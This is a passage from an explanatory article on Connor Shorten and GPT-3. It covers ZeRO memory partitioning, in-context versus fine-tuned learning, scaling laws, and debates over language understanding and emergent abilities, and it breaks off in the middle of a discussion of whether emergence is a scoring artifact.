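# Connor Shorten on GPT-3, scaling and the progress of large language models

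## Connor Shorten's work and the arrival of GPT-3

Connor Shorten is a machine-learning researcher who explains other people's papers in public. Shorten presents Henry AI Labs, a YouTube channel of paper summaries, co-hosted the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in 2020, and now hosts a podcast for Weaviate, a company that makes a database for AI applications. OpenAI announced GPT-3, the language model that made few-shot prompting famous, in May 2020, and nine days later Shorten was on a podcast discussing it. (Connor Leahy, who also spoke publicly about GPT-3, is a different person.)

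Henry AI Labs was already running by then. The blog round-up *7 Essential AI YouTube Channels* recommended it in January 2020 for its summaries of new papers from labs at companies such as Google and Facebook, on subjects from natural language processing to reinforcement learning. The blogger calls the presenter "Henry", presumably after the channel.

The bibliographic page *Connor Shorten* lists twelve of his papers from 2019 to 2025. Three are surveys in the *Journal of Big Data*, on image data augmentation (2019), text data augmentation (2021) and deep learning for COVID-19 (2021). Data augmentation means making extra training examples by altering existing ones, for instance by flipping a photograph or swapping a word for its synonym. This fits Shorten's interest in how much a model can learn from little data. The later titles move toward language models, with papers on fine-tuning them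 to predict the survival of COVID-19 patients (2022), getting them to answer in a fixed format (2024) and having them query databases (2025).

The last two are from the Weaviate period. Shorten's profile on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists vector search and retrieval-augmented language modeling as interests. Weaviate describes the Weaviate Podcast as interviews with its users and machine-learning experts. An episode list for the podcast has 119 entries, with number 106 dated October 2024.

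Readers can check the papers and the company blog posts directly, since both are text. Plushcap, an index of corporate blogs, lists the posts with dates and authors from July 2022 on. Shorten wrote some of them alone, such as a March 2024 post on writing blog posts with a language model, and others with colleagues. Part of the podcast is also available as text. In a Weaviate post written when the show had 34 episodes, its host describes transcribing recordings with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, correcting errors by hand ("Weave8" for Weaviate) and loading the result into a database that anyone can download. Each passage is labeled with its speaker's name, which matters because most of what is worth quoting in an interview comes from the guest. The host liked the interview format partly because an expert guest will refute a wild claim on the spot, which can't happen in a blog post.

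Henry AI Labs publishes videos and Street Talk publishes recorded conversations, so whatever Shorten argued about GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 was mostly spoken, and there is little written evidence of it.

### What OpenAI announced

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. That piece is a token, a word or part of a word, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on everything before it:

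P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The program writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and predicting again. A large language model makes these predictions with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts with arbitrary parameters, runs the network on real text, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the true next token more probable. Repeating this over hundreds of billions of tokens makes the predictions good.

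Before 2020, laboratories usually made a useful product from such a network by training it first on general text, then on labeled examples of one task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. The second round, called fine-tuning, changes the parameters to suit the task. It typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, and each new task needed a new set.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-3, *Language models are few-shot learners* (2020), is dated 28 May. In the paper of the same title, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described a model with 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2. This was ten times as many as any earlier language model, leaving aside "sparse" models, which use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. They wrote each task into GPT-3's input as an instruction, often with some worked examples, and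 let it continue the text without fine-tuning it or otherwise changing its parameters. They called this in-context learning. All the text had to fit into 2,048 tokens, which usually left room for 10 to 100 examples.

Brown and colleagues wanted to drop fine-tuning for practical reasons, chiefly the cost of collecting labeled data for every task. They also worried that a large network fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can pick up accidental regularities in that dataset, so that a "human-level" benchmark score exaggerates how well the network does the underlying task. They added that people can usually manage a new language task from a sentence of instruction or a couple of examples.

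The design was mostly GPT-2's, made larger. Training used 300 billion tokens, 60% of them from a filtered crawl of the web and the rest from books, Wikipedia and pages that other websites had linked to. The computing bill follows from a simple rule. Each token costs about two arithmetic operations per parameter on the way forward through the network, and the backward pass that works out the corrections brings this to six. So

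6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations,

or roughly 3,640 days on a machine that performs a quadrillion operations per second. GPT-2 had needed tens of such days.

### The episode of 6 June 2020

Tim Scarfe, Yannic Kilcher and Shorten host Machine Learning Street Talk's *OpenAI GPT-3* (2020), which runs for an hour and 52 minutes. The first twenty minutes are prepared segments. Shorten explains ZeRO, a technique for fitting very large models into memory, from 0:54 to 3:17. Scarfe then covers the recent history of language processing, Kilcher gives an overview of the GPT-3 paper, and Scarfe goes through viewers' comments on Kilcher's video about the paper. The rest is open discussion.

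Its chapter titles give a fair idea of what people wanted to know about GPT-3 in its second week. The first is "Is GPT-3 reasoning?" A later chapter discusses whether the model can do mathematics, using "system 1" and "system 2", psychologists' terms for quick intuition and slow deliberation. Another compares GPT-3, which processes text from left to right, with BERT, an earlier Google model that learned by filling in blanks using the words on both sides.

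Several chapters discuss problems already raised in the paper. The chapter on "memorization machines" runs for almost ten minutes. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove benchmark questions from the training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have been too expensive. Another chapter covers industrial use. Brown and colleagues estimated that, although training is expensive, generating 100 pages takes about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or a few cents' worth of energy. Another covers generated news articles, which human judges had trouble telling from real ones.

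The longest chapter by far, at nearly 24 minutes, covers the choice of training data, bias, fairness and politics. In their paper, Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 for gender bias by giving it openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations. They found that a male word was the more likely continuation for 83% of them.

The Machine Learning Street Talk show notes attach Shorten's first name to only one segment, the one on ZeRO. The chapter list doesn't show who said what in the others, and titles phrased as questions don't include the answers, so it doesn't establish Shorten's position on whether GPT-3 reasons. The ZeRO segment has a definite subject and is a good place to start on scale, because someone had to fit 175 billion parameters into a computer before anyone could argue about what the model had learned.

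### How ZeRO works

A graphics processor of the kind in use in 2020 had at most 32 gigabytes of memory. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), four researchers at Microsoft, pointed out that such a processor could not train GPT-2 alone, even though the model's 1.5 billion parameters take up only 3 gigabytes at two bytes each. They examined what uses the rest of the memory during training.

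Training needs more than the parameters. It needs a gradient for each one, the number that tells the program which way to nudge it and how strongly. It also needs the optimizer's own records. The common optimizer, Adam, keeps a running average of each parameter's gradients and another of their squares, so that it can take steadier steps. In the standard "mixed-precision" setup, the network computes with 2-byte numbers while the optimizer keeps 4-byte ones, including a more exact copy of the parameters. Per parameter, that gives:

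- 2 bytes for the parameter
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 12 bytes of optimizer state (the exact copy and the two averages, 4 bytes each)

The total is 16 bytes per parameter. GPT-2 therefore needs 24 gigabytes, plus many more for the intermediate results of the computation. A model with 175 billion parameters needs 175 billion × 16 bytes = 2.8 terabytes, or 88 processors' worth of memory, just to hold it.

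Adding processors does not help by itself. In ordinary data-parallel training, every processor keeps a full copy of the model and its optimizer records, so 64 processors hold 64 identical sets. Each processor works through a different slice of the training text, then they average their gradients and each makes the same update to its own copy. The older remedy, model parallelism, splits the computation within each layer among the processors, which must then exchange results constantly. Rajbhandari and colleagues tried this with a 40-billion-parameter model spread over two machines and got less than 5% of the hardware's peak speed.

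ZeRO, short for Zero Redundancy Optimizer, keeps the data-parallel way of working and gets rid of the duplicates. It does so in stages.

1. Divide the optimizer state. With N processors, each keeps the records for 1/N of the parameters and updates only those. Afterwards the processors send each other the updated parameters.
2. Divide the gradients as well. As soon as the backward pass produces a gradient, the processors send it to the one responsible for that parameter, which adds up the contributions. The others delete theirs.
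3. Divide the parameters too. Each processor stores only its own share. When the computation reaches a layer, the processors holding its parameters broadcast them, and the rest use them and throw them away.

The first two stages of ZeRO add no extra communication. Ordinary gradient averaging already takes two rounds, one to sum each piece of the gradients on a different device and one to send the sums to every device. These stages also take two rounds, but the second sends updated parameters instead. The third stage needs the parameters twice, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, so it takes three rounds, which is 50% more communication.

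The table below shows the savings for 64 processors. The 7.5-billion-parameter column is the worked example from Rajbhandari and colleagues, and the last column applies their formulas to a model of GPT-3's size.

| What the processors divide | Bytes per parameter on each | 7.5 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 120 GB | 2,800 GB |
| Optimizer state | 4 + 12/64 | 31.4 GB | 733 GB |
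| Optimizer state and gradients | 2 + 14/64 | 16.6 GB | 388 GB |
| All three | 16/64 | 1.9 GB | 44 GB |

With many processors, the first stage cuts memory use by a factor approaching four, and the second by a factor approaching eight. Only the third stage keeps reducing memory use per processor as more processors are added. By the same calculation, a trillion-parameter model would fit on 1,024 processors, although Rajbhandari and colleagues expected that training one on the hardware then available could take more than a year.

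They built and tested only the first two stages, plus some memory savings on intermediate results. Combined with model parallelism, this system ran models of up to 170 billion parameters on 400 processors, at up to ten times the speed of the best existing system. These runs were tests of speed and memory. The largest model that anyone had trained to completion with the system was Microsoft's Turing-NLG, at 17 billion parameters.

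### Did OpenAI use it?

According to the Street Talk show notes, OpenAI trained GPT-3 "with the help of Microsoft's ZeRO-2 / DeepSpeed optimiser". DeepSpeed is the software library through which Microsoft distributes ZeRO, and ZeRO-2 is the version with the first two stages. The claim is easy to believe because ZeRO had just handled a model of almost exactly GPT-3's size, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the same type of processor, Nvidia's V100, in a cluster that Microsoft provided.

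The GPT-3 paper does not support this claim. Brown and colleagues write that they used model parallelism to avoid running out of memory, both within each matrix multiplication and across the layers of the network. They mention neither ZeRO nor DeepSpeed in their account of the training, and they do not cite the ZeRO paper. Their list of contributions credits OpenAI's own staff with the model-parallel strategy and with memory optimizations for "fully half-precision training". That phrase also means that 2.8 terabytes is an illustration and probably not OpenAI's real figure. If the optimizer state was also stored in 2-byte numbers, with no separate higher-precision copy of the parameters, the total would be about half that.

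ZeRO-2 alone would not have been enough to train GPT-3, because it keeps a complete set of parameters on every processor. For GPT-3 that is 350 gigabytes, about eleven times what a V100 can hold. Rajbhandari and colleagues had the same problem with their 170-billion-parameter test, so they split the model into 16 pieces before applying ZeRO-2. That leaves each processor with about 21 gigabytes of parameters and 6 gigabytes of gradients and optimizer states, which only just fits.

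A paper can leave out a tool that its authors used, so the omission doesn't disprove the claim. But the show notes' only sources for it are links to Microsoft's own material on ZeRO, and the people who trained the model describe a different method. Someone probably confused two pieces of news from the same spring. The notes are unsigned, so the mistake, if it is one, can't be attributed to Shorten, even though the ZeRO segment was Shorten's.

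## Learning a task from examples in the prompt

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no examples, a one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt has as many examples as will fit. They tested one-shot prompts separately because people often explain a job to each other with a description and one demonstration. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with zero-shot prompts, 68.0% with one-shot and 71.2% with few-shot.

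The unsigned show notes from Machine Learning Street Talk point out that this use of "few-shot" differs from the earlier one. Few-shot learning used to mean fine-tuning a model on a few examples, which it then didn't need to see again. With GPT-3, the examples have to be in every prompt, and the model has to infer the task from them. Brown and colleagues kept the name because both methods start with broad training on many tasks and then adapt quickly to a new one.

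The show notes give customer reviews from the website Yelp as an example of what has to fit into GPT-3's 2,048 tokens. Suppose each review takes 150 tokens, including its label (positive or negative). Twelve labeled reviews and one new one take

13 × 150 = 1,950 tokens,

which leaves 98 for the instruction and the answer. Another labeled review would bring the total to 2,100, which is too many. A company with 10,000 labeled reviews could therefore show GPT-3 only twelve of them at a time.

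### The 2021 survey

A year after the podcast, Shorten assessed this technique in a paper with two co-authors from Florida Atlantic University. In *Text Data Augmentation for Deep Learning*, Shorten, Khoshgoftaar and Furht (2021) called recent advances in generative models, including GPT-3, "astounding", but they were more measured about in-context learning. They wrote that it had "likely not yet hit its ceiling" and expected it to improve as models accepted longer inputs, because more demonstrations would fit. They still judged that "methods that continue with gradient updates", meaning those that continue training with labeled examples, "are more practically useful", because in-context learning worked well only in an enormous model.

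Most of the evidence they cite comes from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language-understanding tasks. GPT-3 scored 71.8 on it with 32 examples per task. BERT-Large, a much smaller model that had been the standard choice, scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on 125,000 examples, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. GPT-3's results varied widely by task, from 92% on choosing the more likely cause or effect of an event to 49.4%, no better than chance, on deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

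### Three ways to keep training

Pattern-exploiting training, or PET, makes better use of a small model. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, applied it to ALBERT, a model that fills in blanks and has 223 million parameters, 785 times fewer than GPT-3. PET rewrites each example as a sentence with a gap. A restaurant review x becomes "x. It was ___", and a lookup table called a verbalizer pairs the label "positive" with the word "great" and "negative" with "terrible". The model gives each of these words a score s for the gap, and the scores become probabilities for the labels:

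q(y | x) = exp s(y | x) / Σ exp s(y′ | x),

where the sum runs over all the possible labels y′. Training then has three steps.

1. Write several such patterns and fine-tune copies of the model on the 32 labeled examples, using a different pattern for each group of copies.
2. Have the copies jointly label up to 20,000 unlabeled texts, recording probabilities and not just the winning label.
3. Train an ordinary classifier on the result.

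A variant called iPET repeats the labeling and retraining over several rounds. PET scored 74.0 on SuperGLUE and iPET 75.4, so the survey is right that much smaller models outscored GPT-3 with 32 labeled examples. PET had the advantage of the extra unlabeled text, but Schick and Schütze report similar performance without it. On the word-meaning task, PET did no better than GPT-3.

Prompt tuning keeps GPT-3's idea of putting something in front of the input, but that something is no longer text. A language model begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and a written prompt can use only the vectors that belong to real tokens. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put extra vectors in front of the input and let training adjust them freely, while the rest of the model stayed frozen. In the largest version of Google's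 T5 model, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 20 vectors has

20 × 4,096 = 81,920

adjustable numbers. Fine-tuning the same model adjusts 11 billion. One copy of the model can then serve many tasks, each with its own small prompt.

Lester and colleagues trained five prompts for each SuperGLUE task. The prompts averaged 88.5, the best prompt for each task gave 89.8, and a majority vote of the five gave 90.5. The survey quotes these figures correctly and adds that prompt tuning "significantly outperforms" in-context learning. That is true, but Lester and colleagues trained on the full labeled datasets, while GPT-3 was given 32 examples per task. The result shows how much a large labeled dataset helps, but not which method learns more from the same few examples.

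All scores in the table below are from SuperGLUE's development set, because Lester and colleagues reported scores only on that set. The GPT-3 and PET scores above are from the separate test set.

| Method | Model size | Labeled data | What training changes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, few-shot | 175 billion | 32 per task | Nothing | 73.2 |
| PET | 223 million | 32 per task, plus unlabeled text | The whole model | 74.1 |
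| iPET | 223 million | 32 per task, plus unlabeled text | The whole model | 76.8 |
| Prompt tuning, average prompt | 11 billion | Full datasets | The prompt vectors | 88.5 |
| Prompt tuning, five prompts voting | 11 billion | Full datasets | The prompt vectors | 90.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of T5 | 11 billion | Full datasets | The whole model | 90.3 |

The remaining method, *GPT3Mix* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2021), is the closest to the survey's subject of making extra training data. Classifying with GPT-3 requires running a huge model for every answer, so Yoo and colleagues used it to write training examples for BERT, a smaller model that could do the classifying instead. Their prompt describes the task, such as labeling movie reviews by sentiment, and gives two real examples picked at random. GPT-3 then writes a new review and a label for it. Yoo and colleagues also recorded the probability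 GPT-3 gave to each possible label, so a lukewarm review might count as 70% positive. They trained BERT on the real and generated examples together.

Yoo and colleagues tried this on seven classification tasks, keeping only a small fraction of the real data. With 0.1% of the data, BERT's average accuracy rose from 58.4% to 69.2%. With 1%, it rose only from 75.5% to 79.2%, and three of the seven tasks got worse. Accuracy at sorting questions by type, for instance, fell from 67.0% to 60.5%. The survey reports "massive performance improvements" at the most extreme cuts, which is fair. GPT-3 might have been repeating reviews from its training text, so Yoo and colleagues also collected movie reviews written after that text was gathered. BERT's accuracy on these rose from 57.9% to 75.4% with 1% of the data, so memorized reviews can't explain the gain.

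Shorten and colleagues thought that generative models might make it common to use labeled datasets "solely for the sake of evaluation" rather than for training.

### Does a prompt teach a task or point to one?

Nostalgebraist, a blogger and keen GPT-2 user who had built a Tumblr bot on it, was less impressed. In *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, written in late May 2020, Nostalgebraist described the model as a bigger GPT-2 and doubted that few-shot prompting involves much learning. Part of the evidence was a graph of GPT-3's SuperGLUE score against the number of examples in the prompt, where Nostalgebraist saw a gain from the first example and then "a pretty flat line". Brown and colleagues had described the same graph as showing steady improvement.

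Nostalgebraist's better argument is about arithmetic. Brown and colleagues put 50 solved problems in the prompt before asking GPT-3 to solve another. Nostalgebraist asked what GPT-3 could learn from the fiftieth problem that it could not learn from the first 49. If GPT-3 had picked up addition from its training text, the examples could only "locate the task", by indicating which of its existing abilities to use. If it was working out the rules of addition from the examples, that would be a remarkable general ability for a language model, and Nostalgebraist saw little reason to expect it. Ordinary arithmetic is a bad test of which explanation is right, because it is so common in the training text.

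Some of those who replied thought GPT-3 was learning the task from the prompt. One argued that it must be picking up the pattern there, because it does much better at arithmetic with examples than without, and its parameters don't change. On four-digit addition, GPT-3 got 4.0% right with no examples, 14.0% with one and 25.5% with 50. But examples could also raise the score by indicating which task is wanted. Nostalgebraist suggested a cleaner test, made-up arithmetic with rules that the model can't have seen before. Another commenter objected that plenty of people would fail it.

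Other replies discussed the paper's purpose. Daniel Kokotajlo thought it had confirmed an important prediction, that larger models would keep improving. Nostalgebraist accepted this but didn't find it exciting, and wrote that in practice a few days spent preparing a labeled dataset gave better results than anything achievable without one. Shorten and colleagues concluded something similar a year later, although they were much more enthusiastic about GPT-3. One commenter reported that a better-worded prompt had closed half the gap with fine-tuned models on the word-meaning task, so some of GPT-3's failures were probably due to poor prompts.

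The GPT-3 paper already had a better test than arithmetic. Brown and colleagues put random punctuation or spaces between the letters of a word (as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n") and asked for the original. GPT-3 got 8.3% right with no examples, 45.4% with one and 67.2% with 100. Web pages are unlikely to contain many such puzzles, so GPT-3 seems to have learned the task from the prompt. But it stayed below 1% on words spelled backwards, however many examples it was given. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns tasks from the prompt or in training. They thought the answer probably varied by task, with translation clearly learned in training and word puzzles more likely learned from the prompt.

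Later research supports them. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) cites studies in which examples helped even when their labels were wrong, which makes sense only if the models were using the examples to identify the kind of task. It also cites experiments in which models worked out mathematical functions they had not seen before. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) likewise treats recognizing a task and learning one as separate abilities, both of which researchers have found in language models. So Nostalgebraist was right to distrust the arithmetic results, but examples do more than help a model "locate the task".

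### Longer prompts

Shorten and colleagues expected in-context learning to improve as inputs grew. Some models now accept about a million tokens, enough for almost 7,000 of the 150-token reviews. The extra room has helped, but adding more examples can eventually lower accuracy. In *AdapShot* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B did best on most tasks with 256 to 512 examples, far more than GPT-3 could usually hold. But its accuracy on one of them peaked at 78% with 256 examples and then gradually fell. Another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, dropped from 76% to 73% on a science quiz when the number of examples rose from 256 to 512.

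In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026) tested prompts containing from 128 to a million tokens of sample text. They had two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, translate to and from Javanese and Sundanese. Translation quality improved at first, leveled off at around 16,000 to 65,000 tokens, and dropped once the samples filled more than about half of the available space. In some cases it fell below the score with no samples. The researchers suggest this may be because the model's attention spreads too thinly over so much text.

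Those are small models, and stronger ones may cope better. *QCalEval* (2026) tested models on classifying plots from the calibration of quantum computers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4 with no examples and 84.7 with five. Size alone doesn't explain this, because all five Qwen3.5 models tested, including the largest at 397 billion parameters, did best with one example and got worse with more. Five examples is also a very short prompt by current standards, so we can't infer much from this result about how the strongest models would do with thousands. The survey was right that the technique had room to grow in 2021, but it didn't predict that extra examples could do harm.

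### Labeled data after 2021

The forecast about labeled datasets has held up less well. Researchers still train on them, for the reason Nostalgebraist gave. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), three examples in a prompt worked as well as fine-tuning on 5,000. With more data, though, fine-tuning kept improving while prompting got worse, with a sharp drop beyond 900 examples. The paper recommends starting with prompting and switching to fine-tuning as labeled data comes in.

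Some researchers now combine the two by fine-tuning a model on labeled examples while placing other labeled examples in its prompt, so that it gets practice at using them. According to *Contrast Matters* (2026), this is increasingly replacing ordinary fine-tuning when people adapt a model to a specialized field. Models trained with randomly chosen prompt examples gained little from relevant ones later, while models trained with very similar examples tended to copy their labels. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples fixed both problems.

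The survey's discussion of generated data has held up better than its guess about labels. Salim and colleagues needed pairs of matching English and Javanese sentences, which are scarce, so they took real Javanese sentences and had OpenAI's GPT-5 write the English ones.

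## Scale, emergent abilities and understanding

Shorten and colleagues noted in the 2021 survey that GPT-3's few-shot results depended on its size. In 2020, OpenAI already had a formula for predicting part of what an even larger model would do.

### The scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes and compared their loss, a measure of prediction error. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. When text and training time were plentiful, the loss followed

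L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters and Nc is a fitted constant, about 88 trillion. Ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by

10^(−0.076) ≈ 0.84,

a cut of about 16%, however large the model was to begin with.

The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for GPT-2 and 1.60 for GPT-3. A loss of 2.30 means the model gives the right token a probability of about 10% (as a geometric average), and a loss of 1.60 means about 20%. So a model with 117 times the parameters should give the right token roughly twice the probability. Brown and colleagues credit Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting that a giant model would keep improving, and with applying scaling laws to help decide the size of the model and its dataset.

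Kaplan and colleagues' advice to spend most of any extra computing power on parameters rather than data turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used about the same computing power. By this rule GPT-3, which had 1.7 tokens per parameter, needed some 3.5 trillion tokens, almost twelve times what it got.

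Shorten does not appear to have written about scaling laws or whether emergent abilities are real, though the videos and podcasts may cover them. The closest written statements are more general. The abstract of Shorten's dissertation, *Data Augmentation in Deep Learning* (2023), attributes AI's recent successes largely to "algorithms, GPU computing, and big data". In *Deep Learning applications for COVID-19* (2021), Shorten, Khoshgoftaar and Furht wrote that performance improves with more data, even unlabeled data like GPT-3's. But they thought a million extra pictures from Instagram would be less useful for detecting COVID-19 than a thousand lung scans. They were more interested in which data a model gets than in how many parameters it has.

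### Covering every case with data

Shorten has written more about how models handle inputs unlike their training data. In the 2021 text survey, Shorten and colleagues wrote that deep networks are very good at interpolating, or handling new cases that lie between their training examples, but struggle to extrapolate beyond those examples. The survey calls out-of-distribution generalization the "holy grail" of machine learning, and gives the example of question-answering models that fail when someone adds a misleading sentence to the passage.

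One possible solution is what Shorten and colleagues call "brute force training". The developer trains the network on such varied text that it has already seen something like every case it could meet, so it never needs to extrapolate. They asked whether this was reasonable but did not give a firm answer. They thought it might be better to find and fill the important gaps, but admitted that the gaps are hard to find. Later in the survey they were more hopeful, and suggested using data augmentation to widen the training data until no reasonable test falls outside it. They added that even an unsuccessful attempt would show where the model fails.

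The COVID-19 survey, published six months earlier, raises an objection to this plan. Shorten and colleagues described models failing simple commonsense tests, and noted that the natural fix is to train on those tests as well. A network can learn to chain facts together if it is trained to do so. But neural networks tend to lose old skills while learning new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, so training a model to fix one weakness can make it worse at things it could already do.

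They also doubted that the usual measurements would reveal such gaps. Researchers normally hold back a random part of their dataset for testing, and that part resembles the training data far more than real-world cases do. A rising test error, the standard warning sign of overfitting, is unreliable because in "double descent" the error rises and then falls again as the network grows. A network also often gives no sign that an input is unlike its training data. In the survey's example, carefully chosen noise was added to a picture of a panda, and a network labeled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

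### The octopus and the bear

Some critics thought that no amount of text would give a model understanding. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagined two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and, after long practice, learns to imitate either of them. Then one of the islanders, facing a bear, asks for help making a weapon out of sticks. The octopus knows which words tend to follow which, but it cannot connect them to things, because it has never seen a stick, a bear or anything else on land.

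For Bender and Koller, meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on words has one side of that relation and no way to learn the other. Because their argument is about what text contains, it applies to larger models too.

Shorten and colleagues retold the octopus story in their survey and called the distinction between meaning and form one of the most interesting ideas in language processing, but they did not adopt the story's conclusion. They mentioned work suggesting that text might carry some meaning, for instance because it contains assertions about the world. By "understanding", they generally meant "passing black-box tests designed by humans". A black-box test assesses a system's answers without considering how it produced them. On that definition, an octopus that reliably gave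 good advice about bears would understand bears. Bender and Koller would say that it had only got better at imitation. The definition makes understanding testable but leaves out the distinction between meaning and form that they were arguing about.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, accepted black-box testing and used it against GPT-3. *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020) describes how they gave it short everyday situations to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold has poured a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 had the person drink it and die. In another, someone needs to get a dining table through a doorway that is too narrow, and GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half. Marcus and Davis argued that GPT-3 had learned how people use words in relation to other words, but not how the world works. Their best point is that users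 cannot tell when to trust a system that is often right but sometimes absurdly wrong, and equally fluent either way.

The juice story is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model has to guess what kind of text it is continuing, and a paragraph about a person who can't smell what is in the glass could easily be the start of a murder mystery. The example of the table and the saw is harder to explain this way. Shorten and colleagues also wrote in the COVID-19 survey that models fail at common sense, but they called GPT-3's results "extremely inspiring" and expected the core limitations of deep learning to be overcome.

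### Would prediction lead to understanding?

The strongest reply to the octopus thought experiment came from the pseudonymous essayist Gwern in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after GPT-3's release. The essay starts with how a model's errors change during training. A program that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits to correct each guess. Learning which letters are common brings that down to about 5 bits, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. At 1 or 2 bits the text sounds human for a few sentences, while people need about 0.7 bits.

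The remaining gap between the model and a person is mostly in rare and difficult cases. Confusing "he" with "she" adds less than 0.02 bits per character to a model's prediction error, although every reader notices the mistake. Keeping track of who has died in a story, or knowing that ice cream hardens in a freezer, reduces the error by even less. But a model that keeps improving must eventually get these cases right, because it has already learned the easier ones. Gwern concluded that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction".

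By the same argument, training need not rely on brute force. There are 90,000 five-digit numbers, which make 8.1 billion ordered pairs to add, and no collection of web pages contains every answer. Memorizing sums works at first, but as the examples accumulate, the memorized table becomes larger than a general method for adding, and training begins to favor the method. On this view, developers need only enough examples to make learning the rule easier than memorizing the answers.

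Gwern also recognised that, even if perfect prediction requires understanding, a real model might need more text than exists, or use all its capacity on surface details. The argument had always felt "too much like a magic trick" to Gwern, who changed position because GPT-3 worked. Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, and asked what a further 30% would bring. But the first figure uses base-2 logarithms and the second uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss is 2.30, so the improvement was about 25%. If anything, this helps Gwern's case, since a smaller gain in prediction had produced the same new abilities.

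Nostalgebraist, the blogger who had found the GPT-3 paper disappointing, agreed in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021) that loss would keep falling and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of all human abilities. But Nostalgebraist disagreed about how quickly those abilities would appear, because most of them might require the last small reduction in loss, which no affordable model would reach.

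Nostalgebraist thought larger models mainly "de-noise" what small ones can already do. After fine-tuning, BERT-Large, with about one five-hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, roughly matched GPT-3's few-shot scores on most tasks, so a much smaller network apparently already had the abilities. A blogger called janus had found that when GPT-3 failed to translate French without examples, it had often just repeated the French instead of attempting a translation. So a larger model may score better partly because it is better at guessing what the tester wants.

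Like Shorten, Nostalgebraist preferred further training to prompting and wanted better tests. But Nostalgebraist also expected that future models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not, a prediction Shorten and colleagues never made. They were closer to Gwern in their optimism and expected "dramatic improvements" in question answering and summarization soon, but they did not adopt Gwern's theory of why this would happen.

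### GPT-3's arithmetic

According to Nostalgebraist, abilities grow gradually because training rewards a model most for fixing its worst predictions, so it becomes passable at everything early on. The one exception Nostalgebraist knew of was arithmetic. Brown and colleagues tested eight sizes of GPT-3 on few-shot arithmetic, and the results for the four largest are below. The last column gives a rough estimate of accuracy per digit, calculated as the cube root of the three-digit score.

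| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Estimated accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.8% | 20% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.9% | 21% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% | 44% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% | 93% |

The largest model had probably not memorized the answers to the addition problems. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of their three-digit problems and found only 17. Some of the model's wrong answers also came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating.

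In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases like this from several families of models. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* points out that everything a neural network can do is emergent in the term's older, broader sense, "discovered, not designed", because its developers specify only the structure and the training procedure.

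The cases Wei and colleagues collected include the word-meaning task on which GPT-3 had scored no better than chance. Brown and colleagues had suggested that this might be because GPT-3 reads only from left to right. Google's PaLM, which has a similar design and 540 billion parameters, scored better than chance. The apparent design flaw went away with scale, much as Gwern would have expected.

### Is the jump real?

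Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) offered a simpler explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which won an outstanding paper award at the NeurIPS conference, according to AIhub's interview with Miranda (2024). They argued that the researcher's choice of scoring often creates the jump. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit answer, gets each digit right with probability p, and receives credit only if all five are right. If the digits are independent, its score is p⁵. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 gives

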